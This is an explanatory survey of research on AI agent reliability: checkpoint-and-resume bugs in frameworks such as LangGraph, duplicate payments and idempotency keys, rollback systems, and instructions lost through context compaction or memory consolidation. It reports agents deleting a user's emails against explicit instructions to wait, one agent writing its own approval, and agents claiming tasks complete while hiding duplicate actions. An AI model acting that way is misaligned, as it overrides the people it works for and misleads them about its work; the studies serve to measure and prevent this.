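| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save state that breaks the developer's format | A refund amount of "unknown" causes an error |
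| Consume-once | A paused question accepts one answer, and repeated deliveries do nothing | A double click on "approve" pays once |
| Recovery determinism | The same saved record always leads to the same choice of steps to skip | Two restarts from one record skip the same steps |

Replay satisfies prefix continuation, even though it runs old code again, as long as every earlier side effect comes from the record.

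Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict when the framework receives "approve" twice for the same question. The second message might be an accidental duplicate, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request for a second branch, which it should carry out. If the messages are identical, no rule can get both cases right, and guessing at random will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Khan therefore also requires requests to indicate the sender's intention. Runs must also eventually finish, because a framework that refused every resume would satisfy all six properties.

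Frameworks differ in what they promise about repeating completed work when a run resumes. According to CrewAI's documentation, its checkpoints resume a run "without re-running completed work". LlamaIndex tells users of one waiting method to "make any preceding work safe to re-execute". LangGraph stores the results of completed tasks and reuses them. A developer who moves a refund agent from LangGraph to LlamaIndex could lose protection against paying a refund twice without getting an error or warning.

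### How Khan tested them

Khan first described an ideal resume system in TLA+, a language for specifying a system's possible states and the steps between them. A program explored every state the system could reach. All six properties held in a small version with 59 states and in a larger one with 7.4 million, and a separate machine-checked proof extended the result to systems of any size. Khan then added, one at a time, faults copied from real frameworks. Restarting from the first task, for instance, repeated a side effect within four states. The results show that the properties are compatible and that particular mechanisms break them, but not how any framework behaves.

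Khan ran 47 numbered tests, mostly on five frameworks. He replaced the language model with ordinary Python functions with fixed values, so the results didn't depend on a model's replies. The tests crashed runs at chosen points, in some cases by killing the process, and counted side effects outside the framework. Khan counts a re-run as a violation only if it contradicts the framework's documentation, so the table separates broken guarantees from weaker ones. A dash means Khan didn't test the property.

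| Framework and method | Continues from saved state | No repeated side effects | Follows each branch's answer | Rejects invalid state | One answer per question | Same recovery choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Yes | After a pause, yes; after a crash, no | No | No | In sequence, yes; at once, no | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, two-step approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
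| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, `wait_for_event` | No, as documented | No, as documented | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, checkpoints | No | No | – | – | – | – |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, `@persist` | No, but no promise | No, but no promise | – | – | – | – |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |

In the refund example, the crash happens on Tuesday, while the run is waiting for the manager. All three frameworks that support such a pause recovered from this kind of crash. They kept the pending question and ran the approved action once.

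A crash during active work is more dangerous. In LangGraph, a completed task ran again after a restart even though its result was already stored, which contradicts the documentation. Khan killed a two-task run after each of its five writes to storage, and restarting it repeated completed work in all four cases where the run was unfinished.

CrewAI's failure is harder to spot. After a crash in the second step, the restored run repeated the first step and its side effect, but the final state was correct because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the initial values. If the first step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice and the saved state would have shown one charge. After a crash in the middle of a step, pydantic-graph repeated nothing, but only because it couldn't load its own saved file and so couldn't continue the run.

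LangGraph also ignored changed answers. When Khan answered a saved question with "true", then returned to the same checkpoint and answered "false", LangGraph stored the second answer but used the first. It reuses the recorded answer so that repeating a request gives the same result. This is sensible when the repeat is accidental, but wrong when a manager has changed their mind. In all 80 runs with real Claude models, the tool likewise ran a second time on the old decision.

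DBOS passed every test that Khan ran on it. It took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph's checkpoints to process an approval, but the extra processing time shouldn't matter much if a manager takes three days to respond.

### One approval, sixteen payments

The most serious failure occurred when several processes answered the same question from a paused run at once. This could happen if a manager double-clicks "approve" and two servers each receive a click. When two processes answered at once in LangGraph, both carried out the approved action in all ten repetitions. With 16 processes, the action ran 16 times, again in all ten repetitions. Across 400 runs with different numbers of processes and slightly different arrival times, the action ran 2,628 times instead of 400.

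The cause is a gap between reading the question and marking it as answered. Each process loads the saved state, finds the question open and starts the approved step. LangGraph doesn't reliably record the answer as used until that step has finished, so any process that loads the state before then also finds the question open. SQLite and PostgreSQL, the two databases in the test, gave the same result because LangGraph doesn't check and mark the question in a single database operation with either one.

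A slower action therefore leaves more time for duplicates. Khan sent four answers to one question and varied both the length of the approved step and the period over which the answers arrived. Converted from Khan's figures for SQLite, the average number of times the action ran was:

| Length of the approved step | All at once | Within 0.1 s | Within 0.5 s | Within 1 s | Within 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
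| No added delay | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

If a payment request takes two seconds, a user can easily click again before it finishes. LangGraph's saved state afterwards shows only one branch, so the shop would have to check with the payment service to find the duplicate. Khan ran this test only on LangGraph, so the other frameworks' "yes" for one answer per question covers only answers that arrive one after another.

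Khan's repair, part of a package called REMIT, makes each process claim the question in the shared database when it loads the saved state. Only one claim can succeed, and in the tests the action ran once every time, including with processes on two machines. An earlier version failed because it checked for duplicates when LangGraph saved the answer, and the action had already started by then. The repair is off by default because viewing a paused run also claims the question, unless the caller marks the request as an inspection. LangSmith Deployment's option to reject a second run might also prevent the problem, but the tests covered only the open-source library.

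### How far the results reach

Khan is an independent researcher and the paper's only author. The test code is private until publication, although reviewers can request access, so outsiders can't yet check the results. Other developers had already independently reported LangGraph's handling of changed answers and invalid state, and CrewAI's repeated steps, but Khan found no such report for LangGraph's repeated work after a crash. The tests can't show how often these failures happen in real use.

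The results apply to versions current on July 16, 2026, and frameworks change quickly. Two other LangGraph bugs appeared in the 1.1 series and were gone by 1.2.9. But the failures involving changed answers and invalid state occurred in all five releases Khan tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. The 2.x versions of pydantic-graph have dropped the saving feature. LangChain still promises in its documentation that successful nodes will not be re-run. Before relying on that promise, a developer can kill a test run just after a simulated payment, restart it and count the payments.

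## Actions that happen twice or cannot be undone

Suppose nothing crashes on Thursday. The manager has approved the refund, and the agent sends the payment service a request for $500. After 30 seconds without a reply, the harness reports a timeout. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have paid the customer and only the reply was lost. The agent gets the same error in both cases. Even a perfect checkpoint can't show whether the customer was paid, because that information is in the payment service's records, not the agent's.

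### Ways to respond to a timeout

If an agent requests a $500 refund for a customer and gets no reply, sending the request again can pay the customer twice if only the reply was lost. A more careful approach, called verify-then-retry, is to look up the customer's refunds first and resend the request only if the $500 isn't there. The agent can also wait before checking, in case the service is slow, or ask a person who can see what the payment service did.

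An idempotency key lets the agent retry a request without finding out whether the earlier attempt succeeded. The harness adds a key such as `refund-order-4417` to the request, and the service stores it with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of issuing a second refund. This works only if the service supports idempotency keys.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, considers two further possibilities. The request may still be in progress and go through later, or the network may deliver a single request twice. If the payment service would accept a second refund, the customer ends up with these amounts:

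| What happened to the request | Retry at once | Check, then retry if nothing is there | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| The service paid, but the reply went missing | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| It was still in progress | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| The network delivered it twice | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |

When a request is delivered twice, the agent gets an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check or retry. An idempotency key helps in this case only if the first request already included it.

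Some requests are safe to repeat without an idempotency key. In the billing service that Li simulated, a second full refund of the same charge returns an error. A shop whose payment service does the same can't refund the full price of a coffee machine twice. But two partial refunds of $100, two bank transfers or two store credits could still go through.

### Why checking isn't always enough

Li proves that if a request has no key and is unsafe to repeat, no rule based only on what the agent observes can guarantee that the action happens exactly once. Suppose an agent requests a refund, gets a timeout, and then sees an empty list of refunds. The request may have vanished, or it may be stuck in a queue and go through in ten minutes. The agent sees the same things in both cases, so a given rule leads to the same action in both.

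If the request has vanished, the customer gets paid only if the agent resends it, so any rule that guarantees payment must have the agent resend at some point, say after five minutes. If the request is instead delayed in a queue, the agent sees the same thing for those five minutes and resends then too. Five minutes later the original request also goes through, and the customer has been paid twice, for a total of $1,000. Waiting longer before resending doesn't solve the problem, because the request could be delayed in the queue for even longer.

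If the service guarantees a maximum processing time, the agent can avoid this problem by waiting that long, plus any delay before new payments appear in the lookup, and then checking once. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

A second proof shows why keys work. Suppose the service carries out at most one request per key and answers repeats with the original result, and the agent resends the request with the same key until it gets a reply. Every copy has that key, even one stuck in a queue, so at most one copy results in a payment. The agent keeps resending until the service confirms the payment, so at least one copy does, and the customer receives exactly one refund. For a batch of payments, the service must also resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

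The proof assumes that the service keeps the key for as long as copies can arrive. If it discarded keys after a day, a retry two days later would pay again. The harness also needs to save the key before it sends the request, so a restarted run can reuse it.

### How often agents repeat an action

To measure what agents do, Li built LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Agents carried out tasks such as charging several customers and notifying the finance team, and in most runs the test software injected a fault at a chosen request. The study covered 25,930 runs with nine models, using a minimal harness and three production ones: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

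A ledger recorded every action the services carried out, and a program graded each run against it, so the score didn't depend on the agent's account of its work. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it, because the customer had still paid twice for a while.

The main experiment gave these duplicate rates, leaving out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the test:

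| What happened to the request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but the reply went missing | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acted, but reported a server error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in progress | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models nearly always checked whether the first attempt had gone through before resending, and that was enough when the check could give a definite answer. The weaker models were more likely to treat an error as proof that nothing had happened. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini got a server error after sending an email and immediately sent it again, though the first email had gone out.

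Checking before retrying didn't prevent a duplicate when the first request was still in progress. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a product announcement on LinkedIn, got a timeout, checked the list of posts and found nothing. It published again, and the original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault, asked the simulated human operator and ended with one post. The operator in LIMBO always knew what had happened and took 15 minutes to answer, which is more favorable than conditions in many real workplaces.

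Waiting often failed because agents counted from the timeout, when the email might not have been sent yet. An email sent 90 seconds late could take another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, so it might not be visible until three and a half minutes after the request. An agent that waited two minutes after the timeout still saw an empty folder. In the main experiment, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then resent a request that was still in progress created a duplicate.

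An unreliable lookup led to more duplicates than having none. Frontier models duplicated 28–31% of unprotected requests where a lookup existed, compared with 13% of requests to services without one. When they had no way to check, they usually asked the operator.

The 74% for double delivery mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's requests lacked protection against repeats, rather than how the models behaved. Almost every model had the same rate, because the agent saw a normal success and had nothing to react to. Li injected the faults, so these rates don't measure how often real customers get two refunds. They may understate how often a fault leads to a duplicate, because every task ended with a reminder to do each action exactly once. When Li removed the reminder for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could settle.

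### Keys, waiting and automatic retries

Li then added an optional key to every action that was unsafe to repeat and changed nothing else. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with faults without being told to, so the main obstacle to preventing duplicates had been that most of the simulated services didn't accept keys.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry, for example by adding "retry1" to the old key. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. It is therefore safer for the harness to create one key for each intended action and keep the model from changing it.

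Waiting long enough before checking also works when the delay is short and predictable. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes got 99% of runs right. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, an enforced one-hour wait got 84% right and stretched the average run to 50 minutes. A harness that attached keys automatically got 94% right in a minute and a half. The advantage of keys over waiting depends on how often real services have such long delays, and Li chose the delays rather than measuring them.

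Automatic retries can make matters worse. Many software libraries resend failed requests without reporting the failure to the program that uses them. When Li added this behavior, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The retries hid the timeout from the model, so it couldn't check whether the first request had succeeded before the library sent another.

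A layer that checks before each retry can also increase duplicate actions. In Li's version, the model was told that the layer would verify any repeated request. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3% of runs with late requests, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate on those requests rose from 50% to 71%. The layer also couldn't detect requests in progress. Otherwise, the choice of harness made little difference, with duplicate rates between 26% and 30% across all four.

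Agents rarely reported the duplicates. In 90% of the 1,279 main-experiment runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. A shop that relied on the agent's closing message would usually miss the second payment.

### Correcting one action with another

An agent can try to reverse a wrong payment with a compensating action, such as a new charge that cancels a refund. The idea comes from database research. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long transaction into steps and giving each step a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensations for the third, second and first steps, in that order.

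For the refund, the steps might be to mark the order as refunded, pay the $500 and email the customer. If the shop finds it has refunded the wrong person, it can send a correction, ask for the money back and reset the order. Only resetting the order restores the earlier situation, because the customer has read the first email and may have spent the money.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates compensation for database changes. Before an agent changes a row, a program between the agent and the database saves the old values, and afterwards it records which rows changed. To undo the work, the program restores the old values in reverse order. It refuses to run any request it can't reverse. A payment agent could do very little under this rule, but the restriction may be acceptable for an agent that cleans up customer records.

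Undoing an agent's edit by restoring the old row is safe only if nobody else has changed the same data since. If a colleague corrects an address after the agent edits the record, restoring the old row could also erase the colleague's correction. This is more likely in longer runs because other people have more time to change what the agent edited.

### Holding actions until the work is checked

An email is easier to cancel before it is sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's outside actions in an outbox until the whole task has passed a set of checks. The agent edits copies of files, and later steps use those copies as if they were the real files. If the checks succeed, the system updates the real files and releases the messages, and otherwise it discards the edits and the messages.

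Holding actions back also lets Cordon check them together. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads server logs that contain a password-like access key, summarizes them and posts the summary to a team channel. Each step is routine, but together they would publish the key. Cordon tracks which results came from which sources, so it can stop the message even if the summary rewords the log.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that contained such risks. Without protection, the harmful action went through in all 45. Versions of existing defenses stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon was designed to catch, so the result doesn't show that it would stop every harmful action in other workflows. Cordon didn't reduce the success rate on ordinary tasks.

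An outbox doesn't suit every task. For example, the agent can't quote a payment's confirmation number in an email while the payment is still waiting in the outbox. The release can also time out, and then the shop again doesn't know whether the action went through, so Cordon attaches idempotency keys. After a crash, it resends a released action only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete, and otherwise leaves the action for someone to review.

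### Restoring files and context together

Changes inside the agent's own workspace are much easier to reverse, if the harness restores everything the agent depends on. An agent may start a database early in a task and query it an hour later. If the harness restores only the conversation after a crash, the model continues as if the database were still running.

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured how often an agent's task still ends correctly after a crash. They replayed the recorded actions from tasks that agents had solved on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and caused one crash at a random point in each. The task ended correctly in 8–13% of cases when they restored only the conversation, and in 28–42% when they restored files too. The Crab system also restores running programs, and it recovered every task. The low figures are somewhat pessimistic because a replay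 can't adapt to missing files. With a live model on 50 tasks, restoring the conversation alone was enough for 28%, and restoring the conversation and files was enough for 34%.

Saving all this after every step would be slow, and over 75% of steps changed nothing that mattered for recovery. Crab detects lasting changes to files and programs and saves only those, mostly while the agent waits for the model to respond. With one crash per task, total time stayed within 1.9% of a run without crashes.

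When an agent runs outside the workspace it controls, Crab repeats any command that a crash interrupted. This is safe for a command that only edits files, because Crab first restores the old files. If the command had already sent a payment, repeating it could send a second one.

An agent can also use rollback to recover from its own mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose an earlier point, restore the files and the model's context to that point, and add a note on what went wrong. In one task, the agent ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it had to preserve. It went back to just before that command, kept its earlier repairs and ran the tool correctly. An agent that restarted from the beginning made 26 attempts and never finished.

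Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks and then removed parts of the system one at a time:

| What the agent could restore | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it continued from where it was | 62.2% |
| Files and context, with a note | 87.8% |
| Context and note, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files and note, but not context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |

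Restoring the context without the files was worse than no rollback, probably because the model then worked from a description that no longer matched the files. Leaving out the note was also worse than no rollback, since the agent could repeat the mistake it had just undone. After each failed submission in the test, the agent saw the first requirement it had missed. On real work without such feedback, an agent may not realize that it should roll back.

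The four systems differ in what they can restore:

| System | Files | Running programs | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planarian | Yes | Yes | Database changes that it can reverse |
| Cordon | Yes, if the changes went through Cordon | No | Can cancel actions before release |
| Crab | Yes | Yes | No |
| AgentRewind | Yes, in the workspace | No | No |

None of them can make a customer forget an email, recover a secret from someone who has read it or take money back from a person who refuses to return it. The shop has to prevent such mistakes.

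### Deleted text that still influences the model

A rollback can also miss information on the server that runs the model. To save time, the server keeps a key-value cache, which stores the results of calculations on text it has already processed. Suppose an agent generates a plan to send a confidential report to the wrong address, and the application rejects the plan and deletes it from the conversation. If the application then continues with the old cache, the deleted text still affects the model's output.

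Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this on seven open-weight models. In each case, a rejected part of the conversation had named a recipient whom the task didn't allow. They ran each case with the old cache and with one rebuilt from the cleaned conversation, giving the model the same new text both times. The models sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt one.

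The error rate depended heavily on the model. Two models chose the wrong recipient in all nine of their cases, and three never did. When Zhang and Yang replaced only the words naming the wrong recipient and kept the cache the same length, all 25 errors disappeared. The content of the deleted text therefore caused the errors, not the longer cache.

The error also occurred when the application used LangGraph's own feature for returning to an earlier checkpoint. LangGraph restored its saved state correctly, but that state doesn't include the model server's cache. A developer who inspected the conversation would have found nothing wrong.

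The problem arises only when an application keeps using a session's cache across a rollback. Many servers avoid it by reusing cached results only for text in the new request. Developers who run their own models can rebuild the cache or cut it back to the point of the rollback. Shah and Kathrotia point out that the abandoned work's notes in persistent memory and its turns in the session history also need clearing. Developers often can't see how a commercial model service manages its cache, and Zhang and Yang list those services as unknown.

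## Instructions lost when context is shortened or memory is carried over

Deleted text can still influence the model after a rollback. Long runs can also lose text the agent still needs. This can happen when the harness shortens the context to keep a run going, or when it turns a conversation into notes for later runs.

### One compaction, step by step

A long run can outgrow the context window. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that runs on two of their benchmarks average several hundred thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Some current models accept a million tokens, but an agent that works for days can fill that too. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, responses also get worse as a conversation grows, which is another reason to keep the context short.

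Most harnesses respond with compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a shorter summary. Suppose the shop's owner gives an agent 300 refund requests and writes in the first message, "Work through these. Never refund above $500." One compaction might go like this:

1. The harness counts the tokens after each turn. Many harnesses act when the window is 90–95% full.
2. It sends the history to a model and asks for a summary. Anthropic's default prompt asks for anything that would help the agent continue, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned.
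3. The model writes: "212 of 300 requests done. Refunds go to the original card. Next: espresso machine, $740, arrived broken."
4. The harness starts a fresh context with the developer's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.

The summary is accurate but omits the $500 limit, and the agent then refunds $740. If none of the first 212 requests exceeded $500, the rule had never affected the work, so a summary of progress was unlikely to include it.

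### The email agent that didn't wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked her agent, which ran on the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, ended with "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer.

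Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that compaction lost the instruction. The screenshots show the agent running deletion commands while she told it to stop, but they don't establish the cause. In a reply included in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files and might have missed something.

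In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could produce this behavior. They gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, a similar instruction and OpenClaw's summary prompt. After compaction, a scripted user told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions.

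The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). When the summary kept the instruction, the agent deleted emails in two of 25 sessions (8%). These rates are rough because the sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it can't show what happened in her inbox.

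### How many instructions survive

Wang and colleagues call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint. It governs how the agent does a task and applies until the user changes it or its scope ends. For example, "ask me first" is a side constraint on the goal "clean up my inbox." Without the constraint, the goal stays the same, but more ways of reaching it become acceptable.

The researchers inserted 15 constraints, one at a time, into the first user message of 50 long histories for each of three kinds of work. They compacted each history and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the result still contained the constraint. GPT-5.4 agreed with a human on all 50 cases in a check. The researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, together with the coding runs that worked on those issues. The table shows the share of constraints that survived:

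| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat | Natural coding runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% | 21.4% |
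| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% | – |

The average for the inserted constraints is 17%, but results range from 0% to 98%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, which helped a lot in tool use and research but not in long chats. GPT-5.4-mini had longer histories and fewer trials than the other models, and the researchers didn't test it on the natural coding runs.

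Losing a constraint doesn't always lead to a violation. In the coding runs, the model that answered the test questions chose the compliant one of two options in 80–86% of cases after compaction, compared with 93–98% when the researchers restated the constraint. Many of these constraints probably described what the model would have done anyway.

Several changes make constraints more likely to survive summarization. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, about 36% of constraints in tool-use histories survived when they were in the first user message and 80% when they were in the last. Shorter histories also helped, as did repeating a constraint, though the benefit of repetition leveled off by about 30 repetitions. Labeling a constraint "important" raised survival from 9% to 22% in one setup. When the summary prompt explicitly asked for every lasting constraint, survival in chat rose from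 1–3% to 25–38%, which is still far too low for a constraint such as a refund limit.

Larger models also lose rules when their context is compacted. Salle and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. For the models with million-token windows, task scores barely changed with the compaction threshold, since the agents could reread their own files, so a developer who only checks whether the agent finishes its tasks would miss the lost rules. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

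*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules, including a $100 limit on purchases. No model broke a rule while the full history was in context, but after the history was compacted into a summary, the models broke rules in 30% of tests. In a follow-up with three models, the choice of model to write the summary mattered more than the choice of model to act as the agent. Agents broke rules in 7–13% of tests when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, and in 33–93% when DeepSeek or Claude did.

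Chen used very short summaries, which probably made the losses worse than in many real systems. The difference between types of rule is more informative. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database, by only 6 points. Models often refuse to violate general norms even without an instruction, but a model can't apply a shop's $500 limit unless it is given the number.

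### Hiding old tool outputs instead

A harness can also leave the conversation in place and replace only old tool results with a placeholder. The model can then see, for example, that it looked up an order but not what the lookup returned, and it can repeat the lookup if necessary. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that starts clearing results when the context passes a set size. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that, on coding tasks, using placeholders cost half as much as leaving the context alone and solved about as many tasks as using summaries.

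This result and the losses that Wang and colleagues measured don't quite support Shah and Kathrotia's inference that rewriting the context, not shortening it, causes the loss of constraints. Salle and colleagues point out that both methods in the coding comparison kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the rules in it. Keeping only the last five turns rewrites nothing, yet it lost nearly every constraint that Wang and colleagues inserted.

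Whether instructions survive seems to depend on keeping the user's own messages in the context. Replacing old tool results with placeholders leaves those messages there, so the owner's $500 limit would survive. But if the agent had found the limit in a policy database, a placeholder would hide it along with the other old tool results. Messages and tool calls still accumulate, so a long enough run will need a summary as well.

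### A separate list of rules

Wang and colleagues propose keeping constraints in a registry outside the summary. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting instruction into the registry, and the harness adds the registry to the context after every compaction. The method preserved 90–95% of the inserted constraints and raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96%. Reading the user messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. The small model did worst on limits to what an agent may do, such as "never refund above $500" or "ask before deleting", and missed about one in eight of them.

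Rules that the developer knows in advance don't need to be extracted. Chen's method repeats them after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, and no model using it broke a rule in the main tests. Compaction also caused no additional violations of rules in the system message, which the harness preserved. The registry is more useful for rules that users write during a run.

Wang and colleagues caution that a model may disobey an instruction even if the instruction survives compaction. In the inbox experiment, they repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one failure, the agent wrote its own approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool.

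An old instruction can also lose influence without any compaction. gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant option in 59–71% of tests when the constraint was at the top of a full 100,000-token history, compared with over 90% when it came right before the question and 46–51% when there was no constraint. Postponing compaction therefore keeps the instruction in the prompt, but the model may still not follow it.

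### Notes that lose their source

In memory consolidation, a harness turns conversations into short notes for later runs. Suppose a customer writes, "You always refund my shipping," and the harness saves the note "Always refund this customer's shipping." A month later, in another run, the agent treats the note as the shop's policy, although nobody at the shop agreed to it.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They built 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it directly, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorize the action, such as a third party's report. They then tested seven ways of writing memories, most of them adapted from widely used systems, with seven models.

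At least some claims gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations. The other combination saved none of the unauthorized claims. The count of 48 may overstate how often the problem occurs, because on average the systems discarded 74% of the unauthorized claims, saved 8% with their limits intact and saved 18% with too much authority. Still, about two-thirds of the claims they saved had gained authority.

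Models couldn't compensate when a memory left out the source of a claim. They took the action in 50.3% of cases where the user hadn't authorized it and 49.4% of cases where the user had. Describing the source in the memory reduced unauthorized actions only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label showing what the claim could authorize reduced them to 2.7%.

In a complete system with automatically assigned labels, unauthorized actions fell from 59 to 0 out of 350, while authorized task completions stayed about the same (139 and 140). Labels can't restore claims that the system never saved, and some models ignore them. Even with correct labels, GPT-5.4 mini took the unauthorized action in 33% of cases when the note didn't mention the source. For payments, code that reads the label and blocks the call would be safer.

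Consolidation can also make a claim sound more certain than it was. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes an agent that granted unauthorized access because a casual, hedged remark had become a confident, dated statement in its memory. The paper recommends never relying on a single memory for an important decision. The refund agent, for example, could check a note against the shop's own records before paying.

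### Written rules and enforced rules

Rules in a file can survive compaction if the harness reloads the file. For Claude Code, Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in the project's root `CLAUDE.md` file. Rules attached to particular folders or file types enter the conversation only when the agent uses a matching file, so compaction summarizes them with the rest of the conversation. VelvetShark, a guide by an OpenClaw maintainer, also recommends files for lasting rules, but warns that real safety requires permission gates and tool restrictions.

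The 84–96% figure that Shah and Kathrotia cite comes from *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026). Yan collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and used a language model to identify 870 security rules in them. Two security practitioners checked a sample. Claude Code had a built-in control for only about 4–16% of the rules, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, it can block the command in "Do not run rails credentials", but it has no built-in control that checks the contents of a commit for secrets, which "Never commit secrets or tokens" would require.

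Some of the 84–96% of rules counted as having no matching control may still have been enforced, because Yan didn't count controls that need additional code, and the teams may have used scanners or other checks outside the file. Rules with a matching control may also have gone unenforced, because Yan didn't check whether anyone had turned the controls on. The study covers only one product, and its search found about two-thirds of the security rules in the files. Still, developers can't tell from the file which rules have a control behind them.

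It is less clear how often agents break written rules in ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a rules file on four coding agents and found that they rarely tried to cross the security boundaries. With only 15 runs per boundary, the study could easily miss a rare violation. The file also lowered one agent's score on hidden tests by a third.

### Which rules belong outside the prompt

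A rule belongs in code when breaking it could cause serious harm and a program can check it. Other rules can stay as text, as long as the harness restores them after each compaction. For the shop, that might mean:

| Rule | Where to keep it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund above $500 | A check in the payment tool | Larger legitimate refunds need another route |
| Ask before deleting | A stored approval that the delete tool checks | The agent has to wait for a person |
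| A customer's claim isn't shop policy | A source label that the tool checks | Every saved memory needs a correct label |
| Offer store credit first | Text restored after each compaction | A few dozen tokens, and the model may ignore it |

The check on the refund amount takes a few lines of code and almost no time to run. Most of the work is in handling exceptions and upkeep. One of Yan's examples is a rule to publish software only for a release. A simple block on the publish command would stop legitimate releases too. If the owner raises the refund limit to $800 in a message, the payment tool will still reject a $740 refund until someone changes the setting. This is inconvenient, but it also prevents an email that falsely claims the owner raised the limit from having any effect on the tool. The written rule is still useful because it keeps the agent from proposing refunds that the tool will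 reject.

Checking whether a summary preserved a rule's meaning takes another model call, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that malicious text in the context could mislead that model as well. They suggest extracting constraints from the user's messages before the agent reads untrusted content, and recording which ones each compaction drops.

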